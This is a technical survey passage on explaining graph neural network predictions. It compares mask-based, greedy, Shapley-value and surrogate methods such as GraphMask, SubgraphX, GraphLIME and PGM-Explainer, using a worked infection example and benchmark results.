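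On the four synthetic datasets, PGExplainer scored 0.963, 0.945, 0.987 and 0.907, higher than GNNExplainer on all of them. Its largest gain was on BA-2Motifs, where it scored 0.926 and GNNExplainer scored 0.742. Each graph in BA-2Motifs contains either a house or a five-node ring, and the model has to identify which one. Once trained, PGExplainer took 11 milliseconds to explain a node in BA-Shapes, compared with 651 for GNNExplainer. Its explanations are also more stable than GNNExplainer's, but they still vary with the random seed. Kosan and colleagues measured Jaccard indices between 0.38 and 0.88 when they retrained PGExplainer with different seeds.

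### GraphMask

*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) introduces GraphMask, a method for explaining language models built on graphs. GraphMask gives each edge a separate mask weight in every layer, because an edge can carry a useful message in one layer and a useless one in the next. In a question-answering network, for example, it kept edges linking phrases that refer to the same thing only in the first of three layers, which a single mask on the input graph could not have shown.

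GraphMask also replaces messages instead of deleting them. A network trained on nodes with many neighbours may become unstable when most of a node's edges disappear, even if their messages carried no information. The message $m_{u,v}^{(k)}$ from $u$ to $v$ in layer $k$ therefore becomes

$$\tilde{m}_{u,v}^{(k)} = z_{u,v}^{(k)}\, m_{u,v}^{(k)} + \left(1 - z_{u,v}^{(k)}\right) b^{(k)}$$

where $z_{u,v}^{(k)}$ is 1 to keep the message and 0 to replace it, and $b^{(k)}$ is a vector learned for the whole layer. A small network decides each $z_{u,v}^{(k)}$ from the two nodes' current vectors and the message. Training minimises the number of messages kept, subject to a limit on how far the output may change. It uses the hard concrete distribution, which resembles the binary concrete but can also return exactly 0.

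Schlichtkrull and colleagues share the small network across examples to avoid what they call hindsight bias. A search guided by a known prediction can discard edges that the model used, because a smaller set would have led to the same prediction. They demonstrated this on star-shaped graphs with coloured edges, where the model predicts whether one colour has more edges than another. They define the correct explanation as all the edges of both colours.

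| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search for the smallest subgraph | 100.0% | 16.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0% | 16.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3% | 93.5% |
| GraphMask, fitted to each example separately | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| GraphMask, shared | 98.8% | 100.0% |

Precision is the share of selected edges that are correct, and recall is the share of correct edges that a method selects. GNNExplainer typically kept a single edge of the winning colour. The two versions of GraphMask differ mainly in sharing, so sharing must account for most of the gain in recall. GNNExplainer's single edge is a correct smallest sufficient cause, because one black edge and no blue ones make black the majority, but it does not explain well how the model counted.

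In the infection example, GraphMask's small network receives the same information for $a$ and $b$, so it treats them alike. But the learned replacement can reverse which messages GraphMask keeps. If most neighbours in the training data are healthy, GraphMask keeps the fewest messages by learning a replacement of 0, which lets it discard the messages from healthy neighbours and keep those from infected ones. If most are infected, it keeps fewer by learning a replacement of 1 and discarding the messages from infected neighbours, which leaves the sums unchanged. The explanation for $t$ would then consist of the edge from $c$. Schlichtkrull and colleagues interpret discarded messages as superfluous, but discarding a message shows only that the model can do without it when given a suitable replacement.

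### Greedy search with hard masks

Zorro and Causal Screening build a hard mask one piece at a time, with no training. According to the survey by Yuan and colleagues, this avoids introduced evidence, but a greedy search can get stuck on an explanation that no single addition improves.

Causal Screening starts with no edges. At each step, it adds the edge that brings the prediction on the chosen subgraph closest to the original prediction. For $t$, adding the edge from either infected neighbour, $a$ or $b$, raises $y$ from 0 to 1, while adding the edge from the healthy neighbour $c$ leaves $y$ at 0. Once one of the infected neighbours' edges has been added, adding the other doesn't change $y$, so the method ranks that second edge no higher than the edge from $c$.

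Zorro selects nodes and features. It fixes those selected so far, replaces everything else with random values, and measures how often the model still makes the original prediction. If the random values make each neighbour infected half the time, the model predicts a high risk for $t$ in 7/8 of cases when nothing is fixed. Fixing $c$ as healthy lowers this to 3/4, and fixing $a$ or $b$ as infected raises it to 1. Zorro therefore picks $a$ or $b$ and can stop.

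Zorro's random values help when two parts matter only together. Consider the model $y = \text{ReLU}(s - 1)$ from earlier, which needs two infected neighbours to give a score above 0. Causal Screening may begin with $c$, since $y$ stays at 0 whichever edge it adds first. If we count any score above 0 as high risk, Zorro's fidelity starts at 1/2. Fixing $a$ raises it to 3/4, because the random values sometimes supply the second infected neighbour, and fixing $c$ lowers it to 1/4. This result depends on how the random values are drawn. If they never made anyone infected, Zorro would have the same difficulty as Causal Screening.

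### Shapley values

Removing a part from the full graph and adding it to an empty one are two extremes. The Shapley value averages over all the cases in between. It comes from game theory, where it divides a joint gain among the players who produced it. For a set of players $P$ and an output $f$, the value of player $i$ is

$$\phi(i) = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P| - |S| - 1)!}{|P|!}\left(f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\right)$$

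The bracketed term is the change in output when $i$ joins the players in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly those players come before $i$ in a random order, so the Shapley value is the average of this change over all orders.

In the infection example, $a$ raises the output by 1 if it arrives before $b$ and by 0 if it arrives after. Each happens in three of the six possible orders, so $\phi(a) = 1/2$. The same holds for $b$, and $\phi(c) = 0$. Shapley values add up to the output with all players minus the output with none, and two players with the same effect in every group receive the same value. The Shapley value is the only division with these properties that also gives 0 to a player that never changes the output and gives each player, in the sum of two games, the sum of its values in the separate games.

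### SubgraphX

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which uses Shapley values to score whole subgraphs. SubgraphX treats a connected subgraph as one player and each remaining node within $L$ steps of it as a separate player, where $L$ is the number of layers in the network. To leave a player out, it sets the features of that player's nodes to zero but keeps the edges, because graph networks are very sensitive to changes in structure. It estimates the Shapley value by averaging the subgraph's effect over 100 random groups of the other players.

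A Monte Carlo tree search chooses which subgraphs to score. The root of the tree is the whole input graph, and each branch removes one node along with its edges, keeping only the largest piece if the graph falls apart. Each round follows a path from the root until the subgraph is small enough. At each step it takes the removal $j$ that maximises

$$Q_j + \beta R_j \frac{\sqrt{\sum_k C_k}}{1 + C_j}$$

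where $Q_j$ is the average score of the final subgraphs reached through $j$ so far, $R_j$ is the score of the subgraph immediately after the removal, $C_j$ is the number of earlier visits, and $\beta$ is a constant. The second term is larger for removals with few visits, so the search tries new paths early on and later concentrates on those that have led to high scores. After 20 rounds, SubgraphX returns the best of the small subgraphs it has reached.

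For $t$, we can score every kind of candidate by hand and compare each candidate's Shapley value with the effect of removing it and with the output when only that candidate remains.

| Neighbours in the subgraph | Shapley value | Fall in $y$ on removal | $y$ when kept alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| $a$ and $c$ | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $a$, $b$ and $c$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

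SubgraphX's explanation depends heavily on the size limit the user chooses. If the limit allows two neighbours, SubgraphX finds both infected ones. If it allows only one, $a$ and $b$ tie, and the sampling error, about 0.05 with 100 samples, determines which one SubgraphX picks. If it allows all three, the score does not favour leaving out $c$.

Yuan and colleagues tested SubgraphX on two sets of molecules, sentences converted to graphs, BA-2Motifs and a version of BA-Shapes, using three types of graph network. They measured fidelity, here the fall in the predicted probability when the explanation is removed. They compared methods at similar sparsity, which is the share of the graph that an explanation leaves out. SubgraphX did best in five of six experiments and slightly worse than PGExplainer on BA-Shapes. They also timed the methods on 50 molecules averaging 25 atoms.

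| Method | Time per molecule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX with exact Shapley values | over 10 hours | not available |
| SubgraphX, sampling from all nodes | 865.4 s | 0.53 |
| SubgraphX | 77.8 s | 0.55 |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 s | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02 s, after 362 s of training | 0.18 |

Yuan and colleagues credit the restriction to nearby nodes with making SubgraphX 11 times faster. But the version that samples from all nodes used 1,000 samples per score instead of 100, which explains most of the difference. They thought a good estimate needed more samples when there were more players, though they did not report the result with 100.

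Researchers also judged explanations of molecules by chemistry, but they disagreed about which structures were correct. On one mutagenicity dataset, Ying and colleagues counted carbon rings and two nitrogen groups as correct. Luo and colleagues objected that the rings also occur in harmless molecules, and criticised GNNExplainer for selecting them. Yuan and colleagues then praised SubgraphX for identifying the rings in a smaller dataset of the same kind.

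The gap in fidelity between 0.55 and 0.19 is large, but the test suits SubgraphX better than GNNExplainer. GNNExplainer looks for a subgraph that is sufficient for the prediction, while the test measures how the prediction changes when that subgraph is removed. If GNNExplainer returns $a$ alone for $t$, that subgraph preserves the prediction perfectly, but its fidelity is 0 because $b$ still preserves the prediction after $a$ is removed.

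## Surrogate methods

A surrogate method also runs the target model on many inputs and records the outputs. It then fits a simple model, the surrogate, to these records and takes the explanation from the surrogate. The idea comes from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME was designed to explain any classifier using only black-box access.

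### LIME and its extension to graphs

LIME divides an input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It creates samples by removing random parts, and describes each sample $z$ by a list $z'$ with a 1 for every part that remains and a 0 for every part that is gone. The explanation is the surrogate $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\left(f(z) - g(z')\right)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

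Here $f$ is the target model and $\Omega$ penalises complicated surrogates. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ falls as the distance $D$ between the sample $z$ and the original input $x$ grows, and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how fast it falls. Ribeiro and colleagues used linear surrogates with a limited number of nonzero coefficients, and those coefficients are the importance scores.

The method relies on a complicated function being simple close to one input. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a model may be so nonlinear even there that no linear surrogate is faithful. The parts chosen to describe the input can also rule out a correct explanation. For example, they point out that no selection of image patches can explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

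Applying LIME to graphs requires deciding which inputs count as near the one being explained and which simple model to fit. Yuan and colleagues note that neither choice is obvious, because graphs are discrete and their structure carries information.

### How the neighbourhood decides the answer

In the infection example, the parts are the neighbours, and the output changes only if both $a$ and $b$ are gone. A least-squares fit to all four on/off settings of these two gives

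$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{2}z_a + \frac{1}{2}z_b$$

with an $R^2$ of 2/3, meaning that the surrogate accounts for two thirds of the variation in the output. The weights equal the Shapley values. If we instead fit only the unchanged input and the two single removals, the output is 1 every time, so the surrogate is $\hat{y} = 1$ and both weights are 0.

LIME's kernel covers the range between these results. If $D^2$ is the number of neighbours removed and $p = \exp(-1/\sigma^2)$, then $a$ and $b$ each have weight $p/(1+p)$.

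| Kernel width $\sigma$ | Weight of $a$ and of $b$ | $R^2$ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (all samples count equally) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.061 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.0003 |

With a narrow kernel, the error and the weights are both almost 0, so a user who checked only the error would prefer a surrogate that assigns almost no importance to either infected neighbour. That surrogate is accurate for single removals, while the widest kernel gives the average effect over all the settings. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) lists kernel width, distance measure and sampling method among the parameters to which LIME is sensitive, and warns that poor choices make explanations unfaithful or unstable.

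The answer changes again if the surrogate is a decision tree, another common choice. A tree can fit all four settings exactly by giving a score of 1 if $a$ remains and, if not, 1 if $b$ remains and 0 otherwise. For $t$, the path through this tree tests only $a$. A tree that tests $b$ first fits just as well.

### GraphLIME

GraphLIME (Huang, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) explains a node's prediction by selecting important features. It doesn't alter the graph, and its sample consists of the node and all nodes within $N$ steps, with their real features and the target model's predictions for them. Nearness is therefore measured by distance in the graph, and a node two steps away may have quite different features.

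The surrogate is HSIC Lasso, a feature selector that can detect nonlinear relations. For each feature $k$, it builds a matrix $K^{(k)}$ that records how similar every pair of nodes is in that feature. Another matrix, $L$, records how similar the model's predictions are for each pair. After centring and normalising the matrices, which the bars indicate, it solves

$$\min_{\beta \geq 0}\ \frac{1}{2}\left\|\bar{L} - \sum_k \beta_k \bar{K}^{(k)}\right\|_F^2 + \rho\sum_k \beta_k$$

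The first term is half the sum of the squared differences between the entries. A feature gets a large weight $\beta_k$ if nodes that are alike in that feature also receive similar predictions. The penalty $\rho$ removes weak features, and the first term discourages choosing two features that carry the same information.

This problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a local optimum. *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC* (2023) credits convexity for results more stable than those of non-convex methods. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) proves an upper bound on how much GraphLIME's weights can change when noise alters the node features.

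Stable weights can still be misleading. Suppose that messages in the infection example run both ways and that $a$, $b$ and $c$ have no contacts except $t$. Since $t$ is healthy, their risk scores are 0, while the score of $t$ is 1. Infection then goes with lower risk in the sample, because both infected people have low scores and the only high score belongs to a healthy person. GraphLIME gives the feature "infected" a weight of $1/3 - \rho$, but its weights have no sign, so a reader could wrongly take this one to mean that infection goes with higher risk. This happens because GraphLIME compares each node's prediction with that node's own features, while the target model uses the neighbours' features. The problem should be smaller where linked nodes have similar features.

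Huang and colleagues tested GraphLIME on Cora and Pubmed, two networks of 2,708 and 19,717 scientific papers whose features record the words in each paper. They used it to explain two common architectures, graph attention networks and GraphSAGE. In one test, they added ten noise features before training and explained 200 predictions. GraphLIME and GNNExplainer rarely selected any noise features, while LIME usually selected one to four.

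Another test simulated users who distrust a random 30 per cent of the features. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it, and the simulated users had to decide from the explanation whether to trust the prediction. The table gives the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for explanations containing ten features.

| | Cora, GraphSAGE | Cora, attention | Pubmed, GraphSAGE | Pubmed, attention |
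|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphLIME | 95.3 | 96.1 | 92.5 | 92.1 |
| LIME | 89.3 | 91.3 | 83.6 | 79.1 |
| GNNExplainer | 77.6 | 73.7 | 79.5 | 70.8 |

The comparison between GraphLIME and GNNExplainer is uneven because users rejected predictions under different rules. Users of GNNExplainer rejected a prediction if the explanation contained even one distrusted feature, which would happen for about 97 per cent of random choices of ten features. Users of GraphLIME and LIME rejected a prediction only if removing the distrusted features in the explanation changed the output of a linear approximation. GraphLIME's lead over LIME is therefore better evidence than its lead over GNNExplainer.

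In the last test, users saw explanations from two models trained on data with noise features and chose the model whose explanations contained less noise. With GraphLIME, they picked the more accurate model more often than with LIME or GNNExplainer, whose results were only slightly better than chance. GNNExplainer's result shows a limit of the first test, because an explainer that rarely selects noise cannot reveal which model depends on noise.

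GraphLIME cannot score nodes or edges and does not apply directly to graph classification. *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC* extends it to nodes. According to *QGraphLIME* (2025), which explains quantum graph neural networks, this extension applies HSIC Lasso to many altered copies of a graph and can select connected groups of nodes or edges.

### PGM-Explainer

Vu and Thai (2020) argue in *PGM-Explainer* that linear surrogates cannot express how one node's effect depends on another node. They instead use a Bayesian network, a diagram of arrows between variables with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable.

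PGM-Explainer creates each sample by choosing random nodes and replacing their features with the average over all nodes. In node classification, it records whether each node in the computation graph had its features replaced and whether the model's prediction for that node changed significantly. In graph classification, it records the replacements and whether the prediction for the whole graph changed.

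Statistical tests then discard nodes that appear unrelated to the prediction. For the remaining variables, the method searches for the Bayesian network $\mathcal{B}$ with the highest score

$$\ell(\mathcal{B}) - \frac{\log n}{2}\,\text{Dim}(\mathcal{B})$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the $n$ samples and Dim measures the size of the network. Vu and Thai prove that the nodes kept by the tests include all those needed to predict the target variable. The proof assumes that some Bayesian network represents the dependencies in the samples exactly.

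The infection example shows the advantage over a linear fit. Suppose $t$ belongs to a large population in which one person in ten is infected, so the average feature is 0.1. Replacing the features of $a$ or $b$ alone leaves $y$ at 1, but replacing both lowers it to 0.2, or 0.3 if $c$ is replaced too. With enough samples, the Bayesian network has arrows from $a$ and $b$ to $t$ and none from $c$. Its table gives the probability of a changed prediction as 1 if both were replaced and 0 otherwise, which shows that either infected neighbour is enough.

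If the graph contains only these four people, however, the average is 0.5. Replacing both $a$ and $b$ gives $s = 1$ and $y = 1$. The prediction never changes, so the method finds no relevant neighbours.

Vu and Thai tested PGM-Explainer on six synthetic datasets with planted motifs. Each explainer returned as many nodes as the motif contained, and accuracy was the share of those nodes that were correct. PGM-Explainer scored between 0.878 and 0.965, and GNNExplainer scored between 0.612 and 0.862 in their own runs. The gap was largest (0.953 against 0.612) on a dataset they designed so that no single neighbour reveals a node's role. They also listed GNNExplainer's higher published scores, but those measured how well it ranked edges.

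Two more datasets came from Bitcoin trading platforms where members rate one another, and the model had to predict which accounts were trustworthy. An account in an explanation counted as wrong if it had not rated the target or had rated it negatively. With three accounts per explanation, PGM-Explainer's precision was 0.873 and 0.833 on the two datasets, compared with 0.375 and 0.385 for GNNExplainer. This measure assumes that a negative rating is never the reason for a prediction.

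Ten participants rated explanations for 48 handwritten digits converted to graphs. They gave PGM-Explainer higher scores than both SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, and a simple gradient method. The participants judged which parts of a digit seemed important, so their ratings are evidence that the explanations are plausible to people, not that they show what the model used.

### RelEx and other network surrogates

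*RelEx* (Zhang, Defazio and Ramesh, 2020) drops the requirement that the surrogate be simple. It samples connected subgraphs around the node, records the target model's predictions for them, and trains a GCN to reproduce these predictions. Since a person cannot understand that GCN either, RelEx then trains a soft or nearly hard edge mask on it, much as GNNExplainer does on the target model.

Yuan and colleagues consider the extra network unnecessary, because perturbation methods can explain the target model directly, and they worry about accumulating approximations. The objection is strong when the target model's gradients are available, but when they are not, the surrogate supplies gradients for training a mask. Zhang and colleagues used RelEx on a model made of weighted logical rules, which GNNExplainer could not explain. The soft mask reached an AUC of 0.708 on this model, compared with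 0.522 for the only other method they could apply. On a GCN trained on trees with attached grids, the best version of RelEx scored 0.587 and GNNExplainer scored 0.567, both not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

RelEx can also train several masks for one prediction, rewarding each new mask for differing from the earlier ones. For $t$, this could produce one explanation with $a$ and another with $b$, so the user would learn that there are two sufficient causes.

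The three methods in the survey's surrogate family differ in what they can explain.

| Method | Sample | Surrogate | Explains | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphLIME | Nearby nodes, unaltered | HSIC Lasso | Features | Node classification |
| PGM-Explainer | Copies of the graph with some node features replaced | Bayesian network | Nodes | Node and graph classification |
| RelEx | Connected subgraphs | GCN, explained by a mask | Nodes and edges | Node classification |

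Two later methods, DnX and FastDnX, train a simpler graph network as a surrogate to imitate the target model, then explain that network. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, tested them on accurate models that detect patterns in molecules. When a pattern was present, the average AUC for ranking its atoms above the others was 0.60 for DnX, 0.69 for FastDnX and 0.76 for PGM-Explainer. When it was absent, no atom should have stood out, but on average only 22 per cent of DnX's explanations and 12 per cent of FastDnX's met this standard, compared with 98 per cent of PGM-Explainer's. Proszewska and colleagues point out that explanations from DnX and FastDnX are faithful to the surrogate, not to the original network.

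Chen and Ni (2025), in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, use a surrogate to address introduced evidence. Their method alternates between finding explanatory subgraphs and retraining the surrogate on the resulting weighted graphs, so that its training data includes fractional edges. They report better explanations on several datasets. But retraining may also change how the surrogate makes predictions, so its explanations apply to the original model only if both models still depend on the same edges.

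### When a surrogate's explanation applies to the target model

How well a surrogate's explanation applies to the target model depends first on how closely the surrogate reproduces that model's outputs, ideally on samples not used to fit it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating this agreement and showing it to the user. The main tests of GraphLIME and PGM-Explainer instead measured properties such as how often an explanation included noise or matched a motif.

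A poor fit does not make the weights meaningless, but it limits what a user can conclude from them. The linear surrogate with an $R^2$ of 2/3 gives $t$ a score of 1.25, which the target model can never produce. It also implies that removing $a$ would lower the score by a half, when it would not lower it at all. The weight of 1/2 is correct as an average over the four settings and wrong as a claim about what $a$ does in the present one. Adding a product term to the surrogate solves the problem:

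$$\hat{y} = z_a + z_b - z_a z_b$$

This formula fits all four settings exactly and shows that the second infected neighbour adds nothing. But the number of terms in such a formula roughly doubles with each additional infected neighbour, so the user eventually has to accept a worse fit or use a different kind of surrogate.

A good fit can also mislead. The surrogate $\hat{y} = 1$ fits perfectly when only one infected neighbour is removed but is wrong when both are, so the samples must include the changes the user wants to know about. They must also vary the possible causes separately. If $a$ and $b$ were always infected or healthy together, a surrogate that used only $a$ would fit perfectly, even if the target model used only $b$. GraphLIME can have this problem because it uses its samples unchanged, and two words may always occur together in the papers around a node. Changing the inputs independently,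 as PGM-Explainer does, removes such correlations but may test the model on combinations that never occur.

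## Where the four families overlap

In their survey, Yuan and colleagues sort instance-based methods into four families by how they obtain importance scores. The families overlap because their names describe different aspects of a method. "Gradient" refers to an operation, "decomposition" to a property of the result, "perturbation" to a change in the input, and "surrogate" to a second model that the method builds. Integrated gradients fits the first three descriptions because it uses derivatives, divides a change in output into shares, and evaluates the target model at altered inputs. A method's family therefore doesn't always tell a user what kind of scores to expect.

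### Methods that fit more than one family

Authors disagree about which family CAM belongs to. CAM scores each node by applying the classifier's weights to the node's final vector. Yuan and colleagues put it in the gradient family, which for them includes methods that use hidden vectors. Longa and colleagues put it in the decomposition family, as do Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) and Li, Pang and colleagues in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024). Kakkad and colleagues do so because CAM measures a node's importance by its contribution to the class score.

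Both classifications are defensible. Suppose a graph has three nodes, and the classifier's weights give them scores of 6, 3 and −3. The class score is the average, 2, and the nodes' contributions of 2, 1 and −1 add up to it exactly, so this is an exact decomposition. CAM then sets the negative value to zero, and the remaining contributions add up to 3 instead of 2.

Longa and colleagues classify CAM as a decomposition method but leave Grad-CAM in the gradient family, although the two methods give the same heat map, up to a constant factor, at the last layer of any network that CAM can explain. CAM is the only decomposition method among the 12 explainers in their benchmark, so under the survey's classification the benchmark would have no decomposition methods.

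GNNExplainer masks edges, which makes it a perturbation method, but Ying and colleagues designed it to adjust the mask with gradients, backpropagating through the target model at every training step. Yuan and colleagues still count it among the methods that need only the target model's inputs and outputs. Its objective depends only on outputs, so one could in principle search for the mask without gradients. Yuan and colleagues' list omits SubgraphX, which only runs the target model and needs to know how many layers the model has.

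Perturbation and surrogate methods overlap even more. PGM-Explainer perturbs the graph to collect samples for its surrogate, and RelEx trains a mask on its surrogate. DnX uses a graph network with no nonlinear steps as its surrogate, and Kakkad and colleagues list decomposition as one way to obtain explanations from it. Yuan and colleagues classify SubgraphX as a perturbation method because they regard its tree search as a way of generating masks, but Li and colleagues place it in a proposed fifth family, generation.

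One could settle some of these cases by classifying each method by the step that produces its final scores. PGM-Explainer would remain a surrogate method, but RelEx would become a perturbation method and DnX could become a decomposition method. This rule doesn't help with GNNExplainer, whose scores come from masking and gradients together.

### When gradients and decomposition give the same scores

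Some methods from different families return identical numbers. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved several results of this kind. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output, together with the derivative $f'(z)$ of each nonlinear function on the way. Ancona and colleagues showed that LRP with the epsilon rule and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule do the same with another factor in place of the derivative:

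$$g_{\text{gradient}} = f'(z), \qquad g_{\text{LRP}} = \frac{f(z)}{z}, \qquad g_{\text{DeepLIFT}} = \frac{f(z) - f(\bar{z})}{z - \bar{z}}$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is the value of $z$ for the reference input. The score is the result multiplied by the input or, for DeepLIFT, by the difference between the input and the reference.

For a ReLU, both $f(z)/z$ and the derivative are 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 if it is negative. LRP with the epsilon rule therefore equals gradient times input if the network's only nonlinear functions are ReLUs, $\varepsilon$ is small enough to neglect, and the network never multiplies two signals that both depend on the input. This is why both methods give every neighbour of $t$ a score of 0. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reach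 the same result by expanding the output as a Taylor series. The 2021 paper also shows that gradient times input keeps only the first-order terms, so it leaves out the joint effects of two inputs.

With other functions the equality can fail badly. A sigmoid returns about 0.5 when $z = 0.01$, so $f(z)/z$ is about 50, while the derivative is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP with the epsilon rule did not produce meaningful scores for networks with sigmoids.

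A GCN with ReLUs meets the conditions if we treat the adjacency matrix as fixed. A graph attention network does not, because it multiplies neighbours' vectors by attention weights computed from the same vectors. The result also doesn't extend to the z-plus rule or to GNN-LRP with a positive $\gamma$. Yuan and colleagues included GNN-GI, a simplified GNN-LRP, in their experiments. It scores walks by the gradient-times-input rule, so it belongs to both families.

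LRP with the epsilon rule also equals DeepLIFT with an all-zero reference if the network has no constant terms and its nonlinear functions return 0 at 0. The infection example doesn't meet the first condition because it has two constant terms, and the two methods disagree there.

DeepLIFT is also closely related to integrated gradients. It uses the average slope of each nonlinear function between the reference and the input, whereas integrated gradients averages the slope of the whole network. In tests on images and text, Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods usually gave very similar scores. The scores diverged in recurrent networks that multiply signals, where DeepLIFT's scores no longer added up to the change in output.

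### Removing parts and fitting surrogates

Removing one part at a time is also a gradient method in disguise. If removal means setting the feature $x_i$ to zero, Ancona and colleagues write its effect as

$$f(x) - f(x_{[x_i = 0]}) = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x_{[x_i = \alpha x_i]})}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where the square brackets show which feature changes. This is the formula for integrated gradients with a different path. To score $a$, single removal follows the path from $(0, 1, 0)$ to $(1, 1, 0)$. Since $b$ stays infected, $s$ never falls below 1 and the output never changes. Integrated gradients starts at $(0, 0, 0)$ and therefore crosses the region where the output rises.

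Ancona and colleagues compared single removals with integrated gradients by deleting pixels from an image of a handwritten zero in order of importance. The output changed faster at first with the ranking from single removals, but after about 20 pixels it changed more with the ranking from integrated gradients. They concluded that single removals are better at describing each feature in isolation and integrated gradients at capturing joint effects.

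Surrogates and Shapley values have an equally close connection. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that a linear surrogate can return exact Shapley values. Their method, KernelSHAP, minimises the weighted squared error over all possible samples, with no penalty for complexity. If there are $M$ parts and $|z'|$ of them remain in a sample, the sample's weight is

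$$\pi(z') = \frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M - |z'|)}$$

The weight is infinite when all parts or none remain, which forces the surrogate to match the target model in those two cases. With the three neighbours of $t$, each of the six other samples has weight $1/3$, and the fit is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{2}z_a + \frac{1}{2}z_b$$

Unlike the earlier fit, which weighted all samples equally, this one has no constant term and predicts the correct score of 1 for $t$. Its prediction is still wrong when only one of the infected neighbours remains.

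LIME's usual weights do not produce Shapley values, because they decline steadily as more parts are removed. KernelSHAP's weights, which do, are symmetric. With ten parts, samples that lose one part or keep only one have weight 0.1, while a sample that keeps five has weight 0.0014. According to *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), the choice between these weights significantly changes how a surrogate distributes nonlinear effects among the features.

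GraphSVX applies the idea to graphs. According to Kakkad and colleagues, it masks nodes and features together, records the predictions, and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients are the explanation. They classify GraphSVX as a surrogate method and SubgraphX as a perturbation method, although both estimate Shapley values.

The two methods can still disagree because they remove nodes differently. SubgraphX sets a node's features to zero but keeps its edges, while GraphSVX isolates the node. Suppose the target model returned the average of the neighbours' features. Without $b$, SubgraphX would compute $(1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3$ and GraphSVX would compute $(1 + 0)/2 = 1/2$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues more generally that KernelSHAP's correctness depends on how one evaluates the model on a partly masked input.

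*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) describes many explainers by three choices: how to remove a part, which aspect of the model's behaviour to measure, and how to turn the effects of removal into a score. Single removal, LIME and KernelSHAP can make the same first two choices and differ only in the third. This framework covers much of the perturbation and surrogate families, but it does not cover a derivative at a single point, because computing one does not involve removing anything.

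### Why the infection scores split in two

Every family contains a method that gives $a$ and $b$ a score of 0 and another that gives each 1/2. In the table, an absent neighbour counts as healthy. The last column gives the smallest sum $s$ at which the method uses the target model.

| Family | Method | Score of $a$ and of $b$ | Smallest $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity analysis | 0 | 2 |
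| Gradient | Integrated gradients | 1/2 | 0 |
| Decomposition | LRP, epsilon rule | 0 | 2 |
| Decomposition | DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1/2 | 0 |
| Perturbation | Removing one neighbour at a time | 0 | 1 |
| Perturbation | Shapley value | 1/2 | 0 |
| Surrogate | Linear fit to single removals | 0 | 1 |
| Surrogate | KernelSHAP | 1/2 | 0 |

The methods that give 0 use only states where at least one neighbour is infected. The output is 1 in all of these states, so these methods cannot distinguish the target model from one that always returns 1, for which 0 is the correct score because no neighbour matters. The other four methods also use the state where neither neighbour is infected.

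The results therefore depend on the value that represents an absent neighbour. If it is 0.5 instead of 0, $s$ never falls below 1, and all eight methods that use an absent state or a small change around $t$ give 0.

This pattern has exceptions. LRP considers only $s = 2$, yet it gives $a$ and $b$ 2/3 each if it shares the constant terms equally. This is possible because LRP uses the individual steps of the computation, which differ between two networks even where their outputs agree. Considering the state without infections doesn't guarantee a score of 1/2 either. Keeping one neighbour at a time gives $a$ and $b$ a score of 1 each, and GNNExplainer may keep only one of the two.

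The agreement on 1/2 also depends on the symmetry between $a$ and $b$. In the earlier example of a model that returns the smaller of two viral loads, with $x_a = 2$ and $x_b = 1$, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule both give the entire score to $b$, because $b$ has the smaller load at every point between zero and the actual input. The Shapley value and KernelSHAP instead give 1/2 to each, because they only use the model's outputs with each load present or missing, and the output is 0 if either is missing.

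Ancona and colleagues prove that no such list of scores can describe every removal unless the model behaves linearly. A method satisfies what they call *sensitivity-n* if, for every group of $n$ features, the group's scores add up to the change in output when the group is removed. For $t$, removing $a$ or $b$ alone changes nothing, so sensitivity-1 requires both scores to be 0. Removing both lowers the output by 1, so sensitivity-2 requires them to add up to 1. Single removal satisfies the first requirement, and integrated gradients satisfies the second. If the model is linear, all the methods they compare satisfy the property for every $n$ and return the same scores.

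### Other ways to sort the methods

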